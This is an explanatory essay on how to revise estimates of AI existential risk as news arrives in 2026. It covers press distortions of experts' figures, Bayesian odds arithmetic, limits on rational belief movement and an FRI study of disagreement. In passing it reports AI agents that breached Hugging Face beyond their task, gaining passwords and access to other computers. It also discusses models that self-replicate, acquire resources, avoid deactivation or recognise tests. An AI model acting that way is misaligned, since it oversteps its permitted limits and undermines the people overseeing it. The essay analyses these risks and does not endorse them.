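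Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this charge. One is that companies call AI deadly to make it sound powerful enough to be worth buying. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which large companies encourage rules they can meet and their smaller competitors can't.

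Alexander rejects all three. He points out that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. For example, Amodei and Christiano published their paper on AI safety five years before Anthropic existed, so Amodei cannot have invented the concern to sell Anthropic's products.

Alexander also argues that such a plot would be foolish. Hubinger had just told potential investors that Anthropic did not know how to make its future product safe, and within days politicians were discussing a ban. Coxon gave up his job. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity because writing it required no sacrifice. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the share sale brought in billions.

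NDTV reports that 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale consisted of warnings, including one about an existential threat. These warnings are weak evidence of what the company believes, because a company selling shares has a strong legal reason to list every risk. Investors may sue over a risk that the company left out.

Regulatory capture is the hardest version to rule out, because a person can sincerely believe in a danger and still propose rules that help their own company. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that frightened people may hand power to those who do not deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. Alexander's evidence that the fear is old doesn't rule out regulatory capture. That requires examining who would gain from each proposal.

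Motives can also distort scepticism. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if people think the danger is imaginary, and Turner accused "part of big AI" of behaving like the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm they caused. Talking Points Memo noticed that mostly left-leaning critics of AI had dismissed Coxon's warning by reflex, as more industry propaganda. Its own main objection is that AI researchers know very little about the fields from which an extinction would come, and have no framework for estimating its probability. Even a researcher who is sincerely frightened may know too little about disease or weapons to give a good estimate.

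### How the figures changed in retelling

The Irish Times shortened the timeframe of Hubinger's 10% estimate to 2030 and attributed it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The whistleblower was Coxon, who had given a date but no percentage, so the newspaper had combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. paddo had made a similar mistake on September 13, reporting Hubinger's figure as the chance of extinction "this decade" instead of "within the next decade".

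Christiano's warning also became more extreme in Chivers's article. His statement does not contain the word "extinction", but the headline presented "top AI pioneers" as reaffirming an extinction warning, and the text named Christiano first. The summary below the headline correctly quoted him on loss of control.

The reports of Turner's estimate are harder to check. He gave it at a conference in New Delhi on October 23. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction "or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation" at roughly one in three, and explained that this was an intuitive assessment. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports the estimate from the same talk as a one-in-three chance that AI "will kill humanity" within ten years. Neither article quotes the sentence in which he gave the number, so it is unclear from them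 which version is closer to his words. His September post did not include a number.

If the first report is right, and extinction and derailment are equally likely, Turner's estimate implies about a one in six chance of extinction. NDTV also quotes him saying "It depends on what we do next", so his figure is a warning about the present course.

The deadlier version spread further. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) repeated it in the United States, and Origo's *Tíz éven belül kipusztulhat az emberiség* (2026) repeated it in Hungary, via the Daily Mail. Origo cautioned that the number was a personal estimate with no stated statistical basis. Both outlets also reported Bill Gates's warning that AI could contribute to events that kill a billion people, which would fall far short of extinction.

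The headline of NDTV's Hindi article *चैटबॉट नहीं, ये AI हैं इंसानों के लिए खतरा* (2026) warned that AI could wipe out 33% of the population, although the article itself correctly gave 33% as a probability. This error made the predicted outcome less deadly, but most of the others made it sound sooner or worse, so a reader who collected such figures from the press would tend to overestimate what the speakers had claimed.

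### What was new information

The public learned very little from more people repeating the older estimates. The summer's incidents were much more informative because they showed agents attacking real targets without being told to. OpenAI and the investigators had published their main findings on the Hugging Face breach in August, before Coxon resigned, so in September the breach gave good reason to revise their views only to people who were just learning of it.

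Christiano's and Amodei's changes of mind were also new, and both men gave reasons that others can examine. NDTV reported that Demis Hassabis had also shortened his forecast and now expected AGI within two to three years instead of three to five. Like other shortened timelines, this is more relevant to risk over the next few years than over the century.

Hubinger's reply gave outsiders a reason to trust Anthropic's preparations less, even if his colleagues had known for years that there was no plan. Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private could also matter, because it would mean their public statements had understated their fear. But the claim comes from one former employee, and anonymous surveys had already let researchers answer frankly.

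These pieces of evidence overlap because several of the September warnings were partly responses to the same few events in July. Amodei named the Hugging Face breach as a reason for his change of mind, Coxon called it a warning shot, and Christiano cited recent incidents without naming them.

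## How far should a few weeks of news move a long-run estimate?

Ten warnings about one event are worth little more than the event itself, and a person who forgets this can end up with a wildly wrong estimate. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that a claim is true for every nine that it is false. New evidence changes the odds by a simple multiplication:

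new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within ten years at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. They read a report about AI agents breaking out of a test, and judge that such a report is 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying their odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, a probability of 1.5/10.5, or about 14%.

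Now suppose ten commentators repeat the report, and the reader treats each of them as separate evidence with the same ratio. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 ten times multiplies them by 57.7 overall, which raises the estimate from 10% to almost 87%. The estimate should still be 14%, because there has been only one event. Commentators who have read an alarming report will talk about it whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so each repetition has a ratio of 1 once the reader has counted the report.

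Real commentators seldom just repeat one another. One may have tested the model, and another may know how the company trained it. The formula for correlated answers, used earlier for language models, gives a rough measure of how much information their opinions carry together. With an invented correlation of 0.5, ten opinions carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and the estimate rises to about 19%.

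How far an opinion should move an estimate depends heavily on whether the speaker would have said the same thing anyway. A researcher who has warned of extinction every year for a decade will probably do so again this year, so the latest warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move the estimate, however good the original reasons were. A change of mind is more informative. If the press quotes the ten most frightened researchers in a field of a thousand, readers learn very little, because a field of that size would probably contain ten very frightened people even if the danger were small.

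The effect of a ratio also depends on a person's starting estimate. The outer columns use the final estimates of the sceptics and the worried experts in an FRI study described below.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 0.12% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.13% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 25% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 52.6% | 71.4% |

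If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a worried expert who puts it at 20% both give a report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the gap between their estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 27, even though both gave the report the same weight. A gap that widens after an incident therefore doesn't show that one side is ignoring the news.

### What a quiet year tells us

Weeks in which nothing terrible happens are also evidence, though usually weak. Suppose the world is either safe, with no hazard, or dangerous, with a constant yearly hazard that adds up to a 50% chance of catastrophe over a decade. Suppose also that someone gives the dangerous world a probability of 10%, and that people would survive to notice the catastrophe.

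The probability of a quiet year is 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%, in the dangerous world and 100% in the safe world. The likelihood ratio of a quiet year is therefore 0.933, which lowers the estimate from 10% to about 9.4%. A quiet month lowers it only to 9.95%. After ten quiet years, the person should still give the dangerous world a 5.3% probability.

If the hazard in the dangerous world instead doubled every year, the first quiet year would lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.99%, because almost all of the danger would still lie ahead. So pointing out that nothing has happened yet is a poor reply to people who fear later systems.

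Years without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against a bold prediction than against a cautious one. If a theory gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years and none occurs, someone who gave the theory a 10% chance of being true should lower that to about 1%. Anyone judging forecasters in 2031 will need to know whether those forecasters said in 2026 that a catastrophe by then was likely or only possible.

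### Why a rational estimate has no predictable drift

A person who says 10% today and fully expects to say 14% next month should say 14% now, since they already believe the evidence supports that figure. More generally, today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the person might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule the conservation of expected evidence.

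LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. Suppose someone at 10% sees a one-in-five chance of an incident next year that would raise their estimate to 30%. If the year passes without the incident, they must lower their estimate to 5%, so that the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%).

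Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of many accused witches, noticed that their accusers broke this rule by taking whatever an accused woman said or did as proof of her guilt. Some arguments about AI have the same fault. If a model's misbehaviour shows that it is dangerous, its good behaviour can't also show that it is dangerous and hiding it. Good behaviour may be very weak evidence of safety when a model can recognise tests, but it must count at least slightly in the model's favour. Optimists can make the same mistake by treating a year without incidents as proof that AI is safe, and a year with several contained incidents as proof that the safeguards work.

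Large rises should also be rare. The chance that a rational estimate ever climbs from *p* to a higher value *b* is at most *p*/*b*, so someone at 10% should expect at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. The blogger Liam Robins's p(doom) rose fivefold in about a year, and someone starting where he did should expect at most about a one-in-five chance of such a rise. He may have been that one in five, since 2025 and 2026 were unusual years for AI. But if most people who started where he did had made the same jump, their estimates would have been too low at the start or too high at the end.

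### How much movement is reasonable

An estimate can have no drift and still move too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved that when someone updates by the rules of probability, the movement in their estimate over any period equals, on average, the fall in their uncertainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

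Let *p* be today's estimate and *q* next month's. Because there is no drift, the average of *q* is *p*, so the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *q*(1 − *q*), is the same amount. When the question resolves, the estimate is 0 or 1 and no uncertainty remains, so the total movement a person should expect by then is *p*(1 − *p*).

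Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50%, then moves to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

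If someone starts at 10%, the squared changes in their estimate should add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, on average, by the time the question resolves. If that takes ten years and evidence arrives evenly, each of the 120 months contributes 0.00075. The square root of that is 0.027, so the estimate should move by about 2.7 percentage points in a typical month. If it moved by ten points every month, the squared changes would add up to 1.2 over the decade, about 13 times the expected amount.

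Even that much movement would not strictly prove an error, because a rational person can encounter an unusual run of evidence. Augenblick and Rabin's results imply that a rational person has at most a 0.09/1.2, or 7.5%, chance of moving this much. They describe such limits as conservative, so the true chance is probably well below that.

The figure of 2.7 points assumes that the question keeps one definition and one end date. Someone asked every month about "the next ten years" is answering a slightly different question each time. The figure also assumes that the person starts from a sensible estimate and interprets the evidence correctly, and it depends on the length of the window. If evidence about a catastrophe by 2100 arrived evenly over the remaining 74 years, the typical monthly change would be only about one point.

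Evidence may also arrive very unevenly, so an estimate that hardly changes for years can be rational. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. His chances rise slightly each day without one and fall to zero if he makes one. For a catastrophe that gives no warning, the estimate would move in the opposite direction. With a constant hazard and a 10% risk over ten years, it would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point in each quiet month, with a roughly one-in-1,100 chance each month of jumping to 100%. Nearly all of the expected movement would come from that jump, which would probably never happen.

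In practice, people tend to change their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Those who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so this seems to be a personal habit. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by close to the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations. People probably do no better than the forecasters when they estimate extinction risk, since they may wait decades to learn whether they were right, while the forecasters found out soon.

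### Two months of argument about AI risk

Some FRI researchers brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk and tried to find out what would change their estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts). The other eleven were worried about AI and came largely from AI safety research. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved many of the worried group.

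The study defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a case in which a large, well-fed population permanently loses control of its future.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. At the end, both sides could explain the other's best arguments well, but their estimates had barely moved closer. The sceptics' median for a catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

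The news seems to have caused part of even that small change. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were beginning to pay attention to AI risk. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this attention was the reason. One cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because they thought growing public awareness had made a slowdown in AI research more likely.

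A wave of public alarm can be a good reason to lower an estimate of risk. A person who had assumed that nobody would act on warnings should have become a little more hopeful in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a slower pace. The same events could also be a reason to raise the estimate, if they showed that the companies had less of a plan than the person had supposed.

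The team and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. Nearly all of them resolve by the end of 2030. The question that would do most to reduce disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that the best AI models can, "in the wild", devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation.

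Knowing the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap. The researchers show why with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found that models had these abilities, Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.22% and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap. If testers hadn't found this by the end of 2030, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about one percentage point.

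Other sceptics would react far more strongly than Yael, whose likelihood ratio for the finding is about 1.5. The median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred, a likelihood ratio of about ten. An observation is stronger evidence to someone who thinks it would be very unlikely in a safe world.

The best-known results of 2025 and 2026 meet only part of this crux. RepliBench found many of the component skills of self-replication in 2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained passwords and access to other computers, but neither case shows that models have all three abilities. Testers have four more years to show this.

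Some popular questions turned out to be almost useless for updating estimates of the risk. The median person on each side would not change their estimate at all if they learned whether the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year up to 2030, whether the US government had required tests before AI systems are deployed, or whether public opinion on AI had split between Democrats and Republicans.

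Among the questions for 2030, each side expected to learn most from whether experts it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster would give at least a 5% chance of extinction. The worried group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Nanda, would halve their estimates. If the researchers did, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

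Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely be responding to information than giving in to social pressure. If researchers you trust have all changed their minds, they have probably learned something. Treating their opinions as evidence is sensible, but it works only when those opinions change for a reason. It can also leave the members of a group each waiting for the others to change their minds first.

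With only 22 participants, the exact ranking of most questions is unreliable. The team also chose people because they disagreed, so the two medians don't show how common each view is. Each forecast assumed that a single event had happened, and nobody asked how the participants would update after several surprises at once, which is the situation many people felt they were in by the autumn of 2026.

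The two groups disagreed most deeply about speed. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics' low figure for this century rests largely on the belief that the danger will come later, so news that AI is advancing faster than expected should matter a great deal to them.

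One reader took Rosenberg and colleagues' results as support for the sceptics. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader commented, and one that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably not an exception. Another reader had already made the counterpoint that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on such arguments, because historical precedent favours the other side. Both points are reasonable, and together they make it important to know how good each side's forecasting record is.

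The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament with results on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, so this record gives a reader almost no reason to shift trust from one group to the other.

It also leaves open whether the most accurate forecasters see more or less long-run danger. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn from the questions that resolve in 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. Even then, it will be unclear how much accuracy over eight years should count towards a forecast for 2100.

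### When a few weeks deserve a large change

This reasoning can become an excuse for never changing one's mind. The figure of 2.7 points a month assumes that evidence arrives evenly, but in 2026 it did not. OpenAI's July model failed every run of AISI's hardest cyber test, and its September model passed nearly all of them. If someone at 10% expects half of the decade's evidence to arrive in the next two years, their estimate should move by 4.3 points in a typical month of those years. A single ten-point change would account for only a ninth of the movement they should expect over the whole decade.

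Sceptics should expect particularly uneven changes. For someone at 0.12%, the same formula gives a typical monthly change of 0.32 points, which is more than their whole estimate, so the estimate can't fall by that much. The average must therefore come from many months with almost no change and a very few in which the estimate rises to several times its previous level. A sceptic with a rule against large updates would fail to update properly in those few months, which matter most.

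In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people consistently overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI risk, people will make too much of a viral post and too little of a test result that would have been very unlikely if AI were safe. Advice to "stay calm" would correct the first mistake but make the second worse.

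Repeated revisions in one direction are another warning sign. Forecasters who keep moving their dates for advanced AI earlier have probably been responding too little to news each time. Time passing without the event rules out the earliest dates, so a forecast should drift later when there is no news. The top forecasters who underestimated AI progress year after year could have noticed the pattern.

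The inference is weaker than it looks, because several missed forecasts may come from one surprise, and because the limit on movement applies to probabilities, not dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person's expected value, such as the expected year of an invention, can swing back and forth any number of times, so we can't call the swings irrational unless we also know how uncertain the person is. A long run of small changes in one direction can also be rational, as when a politician's estimated chances rise slowly because he keeps avoiding a gaffe.

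Whatever their view of AI, people can check whether they are underreacting to news by honestly predicting what their estimate will be in a year. If it is more likely to rise than fall, and a small chance of a large fall doesn't offset this, their current estimate is too low.

### Reading one incident and one opinion

The Hugging Face breach and Christiano's statement of September 2026 are good cases for trying the arithmetic. The example starts with someone who, at the start of July, gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within ten years. The likelihood ratios below are judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

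Something like the Hugging Face breach was fairly likely by mid-2026 whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Badly configured tests and rewards for cheating would produce such incidents even in a world that later learned to control its AI systems. But agents that ignore the limits of their task would be more common in a world where alignment was failing. If the probability of such an incident was 60% with a catastrophe coming and 40% without one, the ratio is 1.5, which raises the estimate to 14%. The experts in FRI's *Conditional Trees* study had predicted the same 1.4-fold rise for a similar incident.

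The response to the breach was also evidence. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, which was worrying, but it then paused some training and tightened its controls. Someone who gave the response slightly more weight than the missed warnings might apply a further ratio of 0.9, making the odds 1.35 to 9, or a probability of 13%. Someone who had read the August reports could have reached this figure before any of September's warnings.

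Christiano's statement deserves more weight than most of those warnings because it reported a change of mind. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, which is a different outcome and a shorter period than a long-run estimate of extinction risk covers. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much more likely he was to write the statement if the danger was real than if it was not, than to copy his figure or average it with one's own.

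He had long thought such a loss of control possible, so he might well have written something similar even in a safe world. But he knows the technology extremely well. If three researchers of his standing had halved their estimates, the worried participants in the FRI study would have divided their odds of catastrophe by about five, while the sceptics would not have changed theirs. For a reader between the two groups, a ratio of 1.5 for one such person seems reasonable.

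That ratio is too high for someone who has already counted the breach, because one of Christiano's two main arguments relies partly on the recent incidents. The rest is mainly his judgment that AI may soon automate AI research, and whatever he knows that outsiders don't. If that part deserves a ratio of 1.2, the odds become 1.62 to 9, and the estimate rises from 13% to about 15%. Using the full 1.5 would have given 18%, and the whole difference would have come from counting some evidence twice.

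The result is sensitive to the ratios. A sceptical reader might give the breach a ratio of 1.1 and the statement a ratio of 1, and finish at 11%. A more trusting reader might use 2 and 1.5, and finish at 25%. They can use the arithmetic to find where they disagree, but not to decide who is right. Either reader would need a combined ratio of nine to reach 50%.

The same evidence would raise an estimate for extinction alone by far fewer percentage points. Someone who started at 1% would reach about 1.6%, and perhaps less, since neither the breach nor the statement provides much evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone. On the middle set of ratios, the estimate for existential catastrophe rises by about five points between July and mid-September, three of them before Coxon posted anything.
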